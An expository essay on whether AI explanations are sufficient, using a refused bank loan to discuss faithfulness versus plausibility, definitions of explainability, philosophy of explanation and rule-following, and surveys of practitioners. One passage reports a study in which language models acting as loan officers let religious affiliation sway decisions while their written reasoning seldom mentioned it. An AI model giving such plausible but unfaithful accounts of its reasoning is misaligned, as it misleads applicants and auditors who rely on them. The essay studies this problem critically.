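# Whether Users Can Collectively Judge That an AI Explanation Is Sufficient

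## What would it mean to judge an AI explanation sufficient?

An explanation of an AI system's output is information that someone offers a person in answer to a question about why or how the system produced it. The explanation is sufficient when it is good enough for a stated purpose and audience. People need such explanations because many AI systems extract their own rules from data, and often even the engineers cannot state why a system produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, have developed many methods for generating explanations. Organisations that run AI systems pass these explanations on to customers, employees and inspectors.

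The field has not settled who decides whether an AI explanation is sufficient, or by what test. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers shift between a technical and an everyday sense of the word, and so build explanations that satisfy a technical definition without serving the people who receive them.

### One refusal, four readers

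Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on consumer loans. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month asks for €15,000, and the model rejects the application. The bank gives this explanation: "Your existing repayments take up 45% of your monthly income. If they had taken up less than 35%, the bank would have approved the loan."

Four people read the explanation for the loan refusal. The applicant wants to know what went wrong and what to change before applying again. The loan officer has to decide whether to stand by the refusal or overrule it. The developer who maintains the model wants to know whether it is working as designed. An auditor from the public authority that supervises banks wants to know whether the bank refuses people on grounds it could defend. The bank is the provider of the explanation, the loan officer is a user of the system, and the applicant is the affected person.

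The bank could have explained the same refusal in other ways. The main kinds of explanation are these:

- Feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output: "repayments −40, income +12, years in current job +5."
- Counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the output: "with repayments below 35% of income, the bank would have approved the loan."
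- Local surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complicated one for similar inputs only: "among applicants who earn about €3,000, the bank refuses those whose repayments exceed 35% of income."
- A language model's own account, available where the bank uses a language model to assess applications: "I recommend refusal because the existing debts leave too little room for a new loan."
- An account of internal mechanisms, which traces the output to parts of the model: "a group of units that responds to heavy debt was active and pushed the score below the threshold."

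Most of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact. The alternative is a model simple enough that people can read its reasons directly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Each of those lines could be false. The model might have refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the bank's method might still have produced the sentence about repayments. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that plausibility does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or the model is right. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a method highlights with the words human annotators would have highlighted, which tests how closely the explanation resembles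 human reasons.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a component that learns to write justifications from examples written by people. Its output will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training ties it to the model's computation. The paper also describes a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and believes the accompanying explanation shows the model's real reasoning. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge a false belief that has legal consequences.

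Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not have needed it. A reader's approval therefore measures only how plausible the explanation is. This argument applies to reading an explanation, but it does not rule out testing one by experiment. The developer can change the repayment figure and run the model again to see what happens, which provides information that reading the two sentences cannot.

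Experiments do not cleanly settle whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly and researchers must rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions vary across tasks and models. It treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train language models in ways that favour convincing explanations, and that most evaluations of the models' self-explanations check only whether they sound convincing, not whether they are faithful.

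Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that anyone who looks for a mismatch between an explanation method and a model will find one. They would rather ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice for a particular task or region of inputs. This weaker standard is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

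### Explainable to whom, and about what?

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do and how well, can help make the demand for explainability more precise. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. It defines explainability relative to a target group G, a context C, and an aspect Y of an explanandum X, the thing to be explained.

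Under the underlying definition of explanation, a piece of information E explains X if any representative member of group G who processes E in context C comes to understand X with respect to Y. The system is explainable if someone or something can produce such an E, whether the system itself, a second program or a human expert.

In the loan case, X is the refusal of this one application. If X were the bank's whole lending model, the two sentences about repayments would explain very little of it. Y is the aspect of the refusal being asked about. "Which of my figures counted against me?" and "Did my postcode play any part?" are about the same refusal, but the bank's explanation answers only the first.

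G specifies the audience. A table of the model's internal weights might help the developer but would be useless to almost every applicant. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of a car's navigation system that directs the driver off the motorway because of an accident ahead. An engineer can find the reason for the detour in the log of incoming traffic messages, but the average driver needs a symbol on the map. The paper refers to representative members because any large group includes someone who cannot read the symbol. This is practical, but the definition then excludes an applicant who does not follow percentages, and somebody has to decide who counts as representative.

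C covers the circumstances, including the time available. The loan officer may have three minutes with a customer, while the auditor may have weeks, and something that can be explained in weeks may not be explainable in three minutes.

Later definitions keep this relational form but change its parts. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), Chazette and colleagues objected that the definition doesn't specify what the system should explain. Their own version adds an explainer who gives a body of information to an addressee. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four such definitions and added the goal of the explanation, such as trust or safe use. They also require only that an explanation contribute to understanding, whereas Köhl and colleagues require that it make the reader understand.

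The change of verb determines whether an explanation can be insufficient. If an explanation must produce understanding to count as one, an insufficient explanation is a contradiction in terms, and the question becomes whether the bank has explained anything. If an explanation need only contribute to understanding, the bank can have explained the refusal, but insufficiently. "Contribute" is closer to ordinary usage, but it gives the definition no threshold, so the four readers have to find one elsewhere.

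Leue and colleagues partly supply it. Their final proposal is that information should count as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps a representative reader. To meet the correctness requirement, people must be able to deduce the explanation from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, though Leue and colleagues concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of the surroundings. Their running example is a smart coffee machine, whose engineers can write down what it does and when. The bank seems less able to meet the requirement, because its lending model consists of weights fitted to past loans, with no specification of its reasons from which to deduce an explanation.

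Measurable help is difficult to judge because it depends on what "understand" means. Bohlender and Köhl insist that thinking one has understood does not count, and they suggest testing whether an engineer who has read the explanation can find and fix the fault. They caution that an engineer who is simply given the fix can apply it without understanding the fault. The applicant is in much the same position after reading that repayments should fall below 35%. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which they group as recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. One could then ask the applicant to predict what the model would do with a smaller loan or a higher income, and score the answers. Someone must still choose which abilities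 each reader should have, and the choice will differ between the applicant and the developer.

### Judging the system and judging the explanation

People who read an explanation tend to judge at once whether the system behaves as it should and whether its explanation is adequate. At a minimum, an adequate explanation matches what the model computed. Readers may blame the explanation because they dislike the decision, or approve the decision because they like the explanation. Speith and colleagues make a related distinction between a system having a property, such as fairness, and people being in a position to know that it does. Explanations mainly help people know whether the system has the property.

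The table shows the four combinations for the refused loan, assuming that a heavy debt burden is a proper reason to refuse and a postcode is not.

| | The explanation matches what the model computed | The explanation does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused on proper grounds | Debt decided the case, and the explanation names debt. | Debt decided the case, and the explanation names a short employment record. The applicant sets about fixing the wrong thing. |
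| The model refused on improper grounds | The postcode decided the case, and the explanation names the postcode. This is a faithful explanation of a bad decision. | The postcode decided the case, and the explanation names debt. This is a pleasing explanation of a decision made for other reasons. |

Gilpin and colleagues describe a medical example in which an explanation faithfully reports a bad decision. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced an output, may highlight the name of the hospital printed on a cancer scan. The reader is right to be dissatisfied, but the fault lies in the model. Gilpin and colleagues write, "The explanation is accurate but the model is not." A developer should welcome such an explanation, but a rule that accepts only satisfying explanations would reject it.

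The pleasing explanation is harder to detect, and a lending experiment provides direct evidence of it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in several roles, including that of a loan officer reviewing 2,500 synthetic applications. They made paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute, compared the decisions, and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited that attribute. With one sentence about religious affiliation added, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and a concern outweighed by good creditworthiness when it approved it.

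The applications were synthetic and the models date from 2025, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about any bank today. A single flipped decision could also be chance, so the finding depends on the whole set of pairs. But someone reading one refusal would have seen a sober paragraph about debt with nothing wrong in it. The problem is visible only when someone compares many paired applications, and no applicant has more than one.

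Good results do not distinguish the cases either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, although the highlights contain nothing about how the model reached its output. A loan officer whose record improves after the bank introduces explanations may be benefiting from a similar cue.

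In some settings, a user wants only a judgement about the system. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months with a team in Norway that was building a tool to predict the risk of cerebral palsy from short videos of infants. Established explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could compare it with their own assessment of the child. The trial involved only three clinicians and nine infants, but the result makes sense. The clinicians had years of training, so they could judge the output by their own standard without being told how the tool worked. An experienced loan officer may be able to do the same, but a loan applicant cannot, because the applicant sees only one decision and has no comparable standard.

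### Agreeing on a criterion and checking against it

For some purposes a private verdict is enough. Bohlender and Köhl hold that the members of a target group are the authority on what makes them understand, so an applicant who only wants to make sense of the refusal need not consult anyone else. Accountability, however, requires the bank to answer to someone who can reject its answer on grounds that others can examine. An applicant who says "good enough for me" gives no such grounds, only a report of their own state, which the auditor cannot reproduce and the next applicant cannot rely on. If the applicant is satisfied and the auditor is not, they have not contradicted each other, because each has applied a different test.

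Individual readers are also easy to satisfy. Gilpin and colleagues cite psychology research from 1978 in which people accepted empty information as long as it had the grammatical form of an explanation. A bank that had to satisfy only individual readers could do so with well-written text, and they would then trust its system even if it didn't deserve it.

Accountability needs a criterion, a publicly stated test that different people can use to decide whether an explanation is sufficient. Philosophical accounts of good explanation and legal duties to explain are two possible sources. People must also be able to check that a given explanation meets the criterion. Finding a criterion and checking explanations against it are separate tasks, and success at one does not ensure success at the other.

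The four readers might all agree that an explanation must name the factors that actually decided the case. This criterion is reasonable, but none of them can apply it by reading the bank's two sentences. Alternatively, they might be able to check a claim in the explanation but disagree about whether the explanation is sufficient. If the developer reruns the application with repayments at 34% of income and the model approves it, everyone accepts that the counterfactual is true. The applicant may find that sufficient, while the auditor points out that it does not rule out a role for the postcode.

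Researchers have proposed certification as a way to combine the two tasks. Köhl and colleagues named a standardised certification process for explainability as their long-term aim, and *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (2021) proposes audits from which the public could learn whether a system meets stated explainability standards. Such audits would spare the applicant a check that is nearly impossible for one person. On their own, the applicant can test the bank's counterfactual only by paying down the debt and applying again, and by then the bank may have replaced the model.

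## Can one standard serve every audience?

Anyone who certifies the bank's explanations needs a test for them. The applicant, the loan officer, the developer and the auditor read the same two sentences about repayments for different reasons, so one test may not serve them all. Some researchers think it could, because the model reached the refusal in one particular way, which a good explanation reports. Others think sufficiency depends on the question a reader asks and what the reader wants to do with the answer. Some philosophers doubt that any written test can settle whether an explanation is sufficient, because people will apply the test in the same way only if they already share a way of working.

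### Matching the model

The idea of a single standard is older than AI research. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, place the turning point of the philosophical debate in 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological model. In this model, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. In the loan example, the bank refuses everyone whose repayments exceed 35% of income, and this applicant's repayments take up 45%, so the bank refuses this applicant. Whether that conclusion follows does not depend on who is reading. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, discuss a similar view by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated "correctly explains" as a relation between truths that can hold even if nobody knows of it.

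This way of thinking makes faithfulness the standard for everyone who receives an AI explanation. The bank's model reached this refusal in one way, so if the bank tells the applicant that debt alone decided the case and the auditor that a short employment record alone did, it has misled at least one of them. The developer may want a table and the applicant a sentence, but both should be based on the same facts about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Cynthia Rudin is stricter in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she wants organisations making high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read directly.

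This standard protects readers against pleasing stories and gives the developer something to test. But any explanation short enough to read leaves things out. The researchers who introduced LIME, a widely used method for building local surrogate models, conceded that often only a complete description of the model would be a completely faithful explanation. Demichelis (2024) cites this concession in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* and compares such a description to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it represents and which later generations find useless.

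Suppose the bank's model uses 200 inputs and 60 of them moved this applicant's score. It is true to say "Your repayments counted against you", and also "Your last change of address counted against you" if that input lowered the score even slightly. A list of all 60 would be true too, but almost no applicant could use it. The bank could list only the largest contributions, but someone has to decide how many, and the size of each contribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Repayments of 45% may be the largest factor in a comparison with the average approved customer, but a minor one in a comparison with other people in heavy debt.

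Requiring an explanation to be faithful therefore rules out false statements, but it doesn't determine how many true ones a reader needs. Rudin similarly argues that an explanation can be correct and still omit so much that it makes no sense. Her example is the saliency map, which marks part of an image without showing how the network used it. There are also mathematical limits on how faithful a short explanation of a complicated model can be, but even without them, explainers would still have to decide what to leave out.

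### Why this and not that?

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen built the missing comparison into the question itself. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he gives every why-question three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the question is about, here that the bank refused this application.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The question asks why the topic is true and the other members are false.
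- The relevance relation determines what sort of fact counts as an answer, such as a cause, a purpose or a breach of policy.

The same words can express different questions. "Why did the bank refuse me?" may mean "Why did it refuse me instead of approving me?" or "Why did it refuse me and not my colleague?" The table applies the scheme to the four readers, using invented answers.

| Reader | The refusal, in contrast to | What counts as relevant | A possible answer |
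|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | approval of the same application | things the applicant can change | Repayments take up 45% of income and not less than 35%. |
| Loan officer | last week's approval of a customer with the same salary | differences that the bank's lending policy recognises | The other customer's repayments took up 30%. |
| Developer | the output that the design called for | inputs, weights and training data | The model received a yearly repayment figure in a monthly field. |
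| Auditor | approval of an identical applicant from another postcode | characteristics that the law restricts | There is no such contrast, because the model refuses both. |

An answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the other alternatives, because A". A must be true and must stand in the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class. A question also presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one relevant fact exists. The auditor's question in the table fails the second of these conditions, since the other applicant would have been refused too. The right response is to correct the question, and the auditor learns something useful as a result.

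Van Fraassen then evaluates an answer, A, against background knowledge by how probable A is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers, including whether another answer makes it irrelevant. The repayment figure is likely to be correct, because the bank has the applicant's accounts. It also favours refusal over approval if the model refuses most people above 35%. But suppose the auditor discovers that the model refuses nearly everyone from this postcode, whatever their repayments. Once the auditor knows the postcode, the repayment figure no longer helps explain the refusal, even though it is still true.

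On this theory, the applicant and the auditor can receive different sufficient answers without contradiction because they asked different questions, but each answer must be true of the model. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon identified a serious gap in the theory. Van Fraassen places no restriction on the relevance relation, so any truth can explain any other if the relation is strange enough. An astrologer could count the positions of the planets as relevant, and a bank that chose the relevance relation for its own explanations could pick a convenient one. The theory identifies what the four readers must agree on before they can judge an answer, but their grounds for agreeing have to come from elsewhere.

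*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and drew out four findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls that alternative the foil. They rarely expect the complete cause, and pick one or two causes from a list that may be endless. They find a cause more satisfying than a probability, so "people with your profile often default" works less well than an account of what makes them default. Explaining is also social, since explainers tailor their explanations to what they think the listener already believes.

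The foil helps determine what an explanation can leave out. If the applicant compares herself with a colleague on the same salary, the bank can omit income, because it does not distinguish the two cases. But Miller's findings describe what people ask for and accept, not what they should accept. He notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. An explanation fitted to the applicant's beliefs may also leave a false belief uncorrected, such as the belief that the bank never looks at postcodes.

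### Declaring the purpose first

Besold and Uckelman count a reason as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and at least approximates the truth. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why the bank refused a loan, but it usually fails as an explanation because the applicant can do nothing with it. Besold and Uckelman deliberately leave open how much truth an explanation needs.

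They also conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's knowledge and needs are private. If this were right, no auditor could certify an explanation on an applicant's behalf. The claim seems right about the feeling of having understood, but it is less convincing about the ability to act on an explanation, which other people can observe. For example, an auditor could test a hundred applicants on which changes would lead to approval.

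*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 100 publications and lists nearly thirty desiderata, meaning the interests, needs and demands that people have regarding AI systems. It assigns these to five classes of people. Users such as loan officers want a usable system and the right amount of trust in it, while developers want to verify that the system works as intended. Affected people want fairness. Deployers, the organisations that put a system into use, want it to be accepted and to comply with the law, and regulators want to know who is accountable for mistakes. Langer and colleagues caution that most of the publications claim that explanations serve these ends without testing whether they do. Where a publication named no class of people, they often used common sense to choose one. The list therefore shows what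 researchers attribute to each audience, which is different evidence from surveys of the audiences themselves.

Two philosophers have proposed ways to match explanations to purposes. Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), sorts the questions that people in different roles ask about a system, such as what it does, why it does it and how it works inside. He counts an explanation as successful if it lets the person perform their role. Oliver Buchholz, in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), judges each explanation method as a means to an end, given what needs explaining, to whom and for what goal. A counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. It is much less suitable for an auditor looking for discrimination, since the applicant's postcode may have affected the decision even if the explanation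 doesn't mention it.

A group whose members have different purposes can share a conditional criterion of this kind. The four readers might write, "An explanation is sufficient for deciding what to change before reapplying if it names a change that would have reversed the decision and that the applicant could make within a year." The auditor doesn't want to borrow money but can still apply this test and agree with the developer about the result.

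However, someone must choose which purpose to declare, and the bank has an interest in the choice. If the declared purpose is to make customers accept decisions, a persuasive falsehood can be sufficient. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that some desiderata are unjustifiable and look to ethics and law to determine which ones. Their example is a job candidate who asks why she scored badly on a selection test. An honest answer might let candidates game the test and make it worthless.

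Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, narrows the choice to two purposes. Explanations should support the autonomy of people who make decisions with an algorithm, such as the loan officer, and the warranted trust of people who receive those decisions, such as the applicant. Warranted trust excludes trust that the bank has won with a good story. Cheon leaves the question of which kinds of explanation would achieve either purpose for later work. He also holds that other duties can outweigh the duty to make algorithms explicable, for instance when an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately. A further argument about what decision-makers owe the public might select the purposes in another way.

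Even a well-chosen purpose can leave unclear what an explanation must contain. "To let the applicant contest the decision" does not determine whether the applicant needs two factors or ten. The test about reapplying is more precise because it names an action, a time limit and a result that the developer can check. It would be hard to write an equally exact test for some other purposes, such as letting a loan officer exercise independent judgement.

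Mixed purposes also produce several explanations of one refusal, and these must be consistent with each other. Faithfulness can be the minimum requirement for every audience. The applicant's sentence, the developer's table and the auditor's report may select different facts, but each must be true of the same model. Declared purposes then determine which of those facts each audience needs. Requiring both seems more defensible than requiring either alone, since faithfulness doesn't determine what can be left out, and a false explanation can still serve its declared purpose.

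### Rules do not apply themselves

Suppose the four readers accept all this and write down a criterion for the auditor: "An explanation must name the main factors that decided the case." They still have to apply it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a general difficulty about applying rules. He imagines a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2, writes the correct numbers up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way.

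The teacher cannot correct the pupil just by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they fit both ways of continuing. Repeating "add 2" does not help either if the pupil takes it to mean "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Any interpretation the teacher offers is another rule, which the pupil can also misapply. Wittgenstein still thought that people can follow rules. He held that they can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do as a result of training and custom.

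Saul Kripke gave the argument a sharper form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invents an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Someone who has never added numbers that large answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic asks what shows that this person meant "plus" all along and not "quus", which would give 5. The person's past answers fit both operations, and any instruction the person followed is open to the same doubt.

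Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about the individual answers the sceptic, and turns to the community. People accept that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct the person otherwise. For someone considered alone, there is no difference between following the rule and only seeming to follow it. Many scholars reject this as a reading of Wittgenstein. The view itself is also open to the objection that agreement shows a community is uniform but does not obviously make it correct.

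The same difficulty can arise at the bank. Two auditors learn what "main factors" means from fifty explanations that their authority has approved, each of which names one or two factors. In the next case, six factors contributed about equally. One auditor passes an explanation that names two of them, the other demands all six, and both believe they are applying the criterion as before. The authority could specify that a main factor supplies at least 10% of the total contribution, but the auditors would then need a way to divide the contribution between overlapping inputs, such as income and job title.

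Such definitions are still worth writing because each one removes some disputes. The argument also applies to arithmetic, where people agree almost perfectly about 68 + 57 because they had the same training. It matters more for AI explanations, where a doctor, a programmer and a borrower have learned to respond to different things.

### Explanations inside a working practice

Demichelis applies Wittgenstein's argument to AI systems. He recalls an image classifier that associated snow with wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Developers train such systems on examples because they cannot write down rules for recognising a wolf. He argues that searching the system for the rule by which it applies the word "wolf" is therefore futile. He recommends speaking of partial interpretations instead of full explanations. He also supports involving users and affected people,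 since only an exchange with other people shows whether they have understood.

Demichelis makes a persuasive case against hoping for a complete account of what "wolf" or "creditworthy" amounts to inside a network. His argument is less persuasive for narrower questions. For example, the developer can find out whether the model would have approved this application with repayments at 34% by rerunning it with that figure. Demichelis also thinks it would be unacceptable to stop trying to interpret systems that discriminate.

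In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) also locate understanding in shared practice, but they draw on human-computer interaction research, theories of embodied cognition and Paul Grice's account of communication rather than Wittgenstein. They consider a system explainable to the extent that it gives people stable ways to predict, check and repair what is happening while they work.

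They illustrate this with an invented clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace (ECG), 1 for elevated troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and 0.5 for an age above 65. It subtracts 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart, and it fast-tracks patients who score at least 2. One patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. When a blood test shows elevated troponin, the score rises to 2.5. A physician asks why the patient is now on the fast track, and the nurse replies, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated."

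The nurse's answer shows how a practice can determine what an explanation leaves out. She omits the patient's age because the other two factors already reach the threshold. She also omits the absence of another clear cause, even though such a cause would have lowered the score to 1.5, below the threshold. Her answer is logically incomplete, but it is enough for the physician, who knows the rule and can look up the remaining field. The same words might mislead a patient who had never seen the score.

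The clinic later adds a chat assistant built on a language model. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the assistant answers that it depends on the overall picture. The staff cannot count on a given change in the facts to produce a given change in the recommendation, so they cannot hold the assistant to its reasons. Pafla and colleagues limit this criticism to open-ended chat systems. They expect that larger models could do better if designers gave people something stable to edit and test.

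In their second clinic example, patients hold numbered tickets, and the screen calls 7, 9, 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays "Triage override applied" and lists factors such as stronger symptoms, but people keep arguing and the queue breaks down. A senior clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will also be emergencies, and that the numbers will then run in order again. She points to a banner that will mark every exception and show which ticket comes next, and people sit down. Pafla and colleagues observe that she revealed nothing about the assistant's internal state. Her explanation worked because it restored the shared rule and told people what to do.

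This explanation seems sufficient for running a waiting room, but it would not be enough to find out whether the assistant ranks patients properly. The clerk's announcement could have calmed the room just as well if a software fault had caused ticket 31 to be called. The scenario is also fictional, so it illustrates the theory but is not evidence for it.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested explanations that follow people's own ways of reasoning. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then prompted ChatGPT to classify reviews and justify its verdicts with the cues the interviewees had mentioned, such as awkward language or a lack of personal detail. They deliberately did not try to reproduce ChatGPT's internal logic. In six rounds, 166 online participants compared these explanations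 with highlighting of the words that had influenced a different classifier.

Participants clearly preferred the texts. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the average was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. The understandability score included a question about which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, but the study did not measure whether either explanation was faithful. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.99), so participants may have been giving the same overall judgment each time. The results show that explanations in familiar terms appeal to people, but not that participants learned how ChatGPT had classified the reviews.

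Naveed and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. An explanation can be formally faithful but mean nothing to its readers, or make sense to them without any assurance that it matches the model. They propose "double accountability", which requires two separate assessments. The first, model-fit, is whether the explanation makes the system's decision procedure intelligible and open to checking. The second, world-fit, is whether it connects the decision to evidence that people in the field can recognise and assess. In the loan example, a statement about repayments has world-fit if lenders accept heavy debt as a ground for refusal, but it has model-fit only if the model based its decision on debt.

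### Where no practice exists yet

Existing practice can help the four readers judge world-fit, but they may have little practice to appeal to when judging model-fit. Loan officers have long experience of judging whether a reason is a good ground for refusing credit, but no comparable experience of judging whether a sentence about repayments is adequate evidence of what a model computed. For model-fit, they may lack the kind of shared knowledge that allowed the clerk to repair the queue, since everyone in that room already knew how queues work.

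On Kripke's reading, if no community has settled responses to explanations of a certain kind, nothing yet makes one auditor's verdict right and another's wrong. A regulator could still start a practice by publishing worked cases with a verdict and reasons for each, having auditors judge new cases separately, comparing the results, and adding the disputed cases to the collection. Courts develop the meaning of vague legal terms in a similar way, through precedents.

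The people who select the first cases would strongly influence the result. If banks supplied all the cases, explanations that suit banks might become the norm. The worked cases would also have to include experiments on the model, such as rerunning applications with a different postcode. Otherwise, auditors who all admire fluent writing could agree closely on false explanations. How much training auditors would need depends partly on how much people's judgements of explanations already agree, which researchers can measure.

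## Do people agree when they judge explanations?

People who rate the overall quality of an explanation usually agree only a little more than they would by chance. They agree more when they answer a narrow question, such as which words show that a film reviewer liked the film. A regulator that wanted a bank's auditors to reach the same verdicts on explanations would need to know how much they disagree at first, and why.

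### How practitioners check explanations

Many people who work with explanation methods have no settled way to check the results. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only models that people can read directly, so the main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. Of these 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry.

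Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. All 34 also answered a separate question, which allowed several answers, about how they had evaluated correctness. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks suited to the subject, 12 had used a quantitative measure, and four had run a user study. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

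People most often check explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility, not faithfulness. But checking quality can be difficult even when explanations are faithful by design. Three of the nine people who had used only readable models, which provide such explanations, also reported not knowing how to check quality. They may have been unsure whether the explanations were complete or useful.

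With only 34 people, the true share who do not know how to check quality could be anywhere between about 30% and 60%, even if the sample were random. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. Of the 34, 26 thought the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so many were satisfied with tools whose output they had checked informally or not at all.

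Practitioners get little help from the research literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only about 11% claimed to define explainability formally, and a similar share claimed to include a user study. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 22 of 25 spot checks.

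Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers. Researchers should define precisely what they want to explain and to whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that fits their aim. They should also name a real use and test the explanation with people in that setting. If researchers use automated measures instead of such tests, they should first show that the measures predict how well people perform the task.

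The paper argues that explainability researchers can't rely on standards emerging from trying out methods, as happened in deep learning, because they have no signal of progress comparable to seeing a model's predictions improve. The checklist would at least make clear what people are supposed to judge, but it would not set a pass mark.

### When explanation methods contradict each other

Practitioners can also check one explanation method against another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about this practice. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

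The data scientists saw a disagreement when two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. They did not mind different scores, because the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the three kinds of disagreement into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the refused loan, and the reader looks at the top three features (k = 3). A minus sign means the feature counted against the applicant.

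| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | repayments (−) | repayments (−) |
| 2 | income (+) | postcode (−) |
| 3 | years in current job (+) | income (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two lists have in common. Both lists contain repayments and income, so it is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only common features in the same position, which leaves repayments and gives 1/3. Sign agreement counts only common features with the same sign and is also 1/3, because income has a different sign in each list. A stricter measure requires the same position and the same sign. The other two measures compare the order of features that the reader selects, for instance whether salary matters more than credit score.

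Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data that described criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

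For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored large regions or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both test a model by altering its input, shared about 95% of their top features when they scored the same large regions of each picture. Two other methods scored individual pixels, and their rankings were practically unrelated (rank correlation of 0.001).

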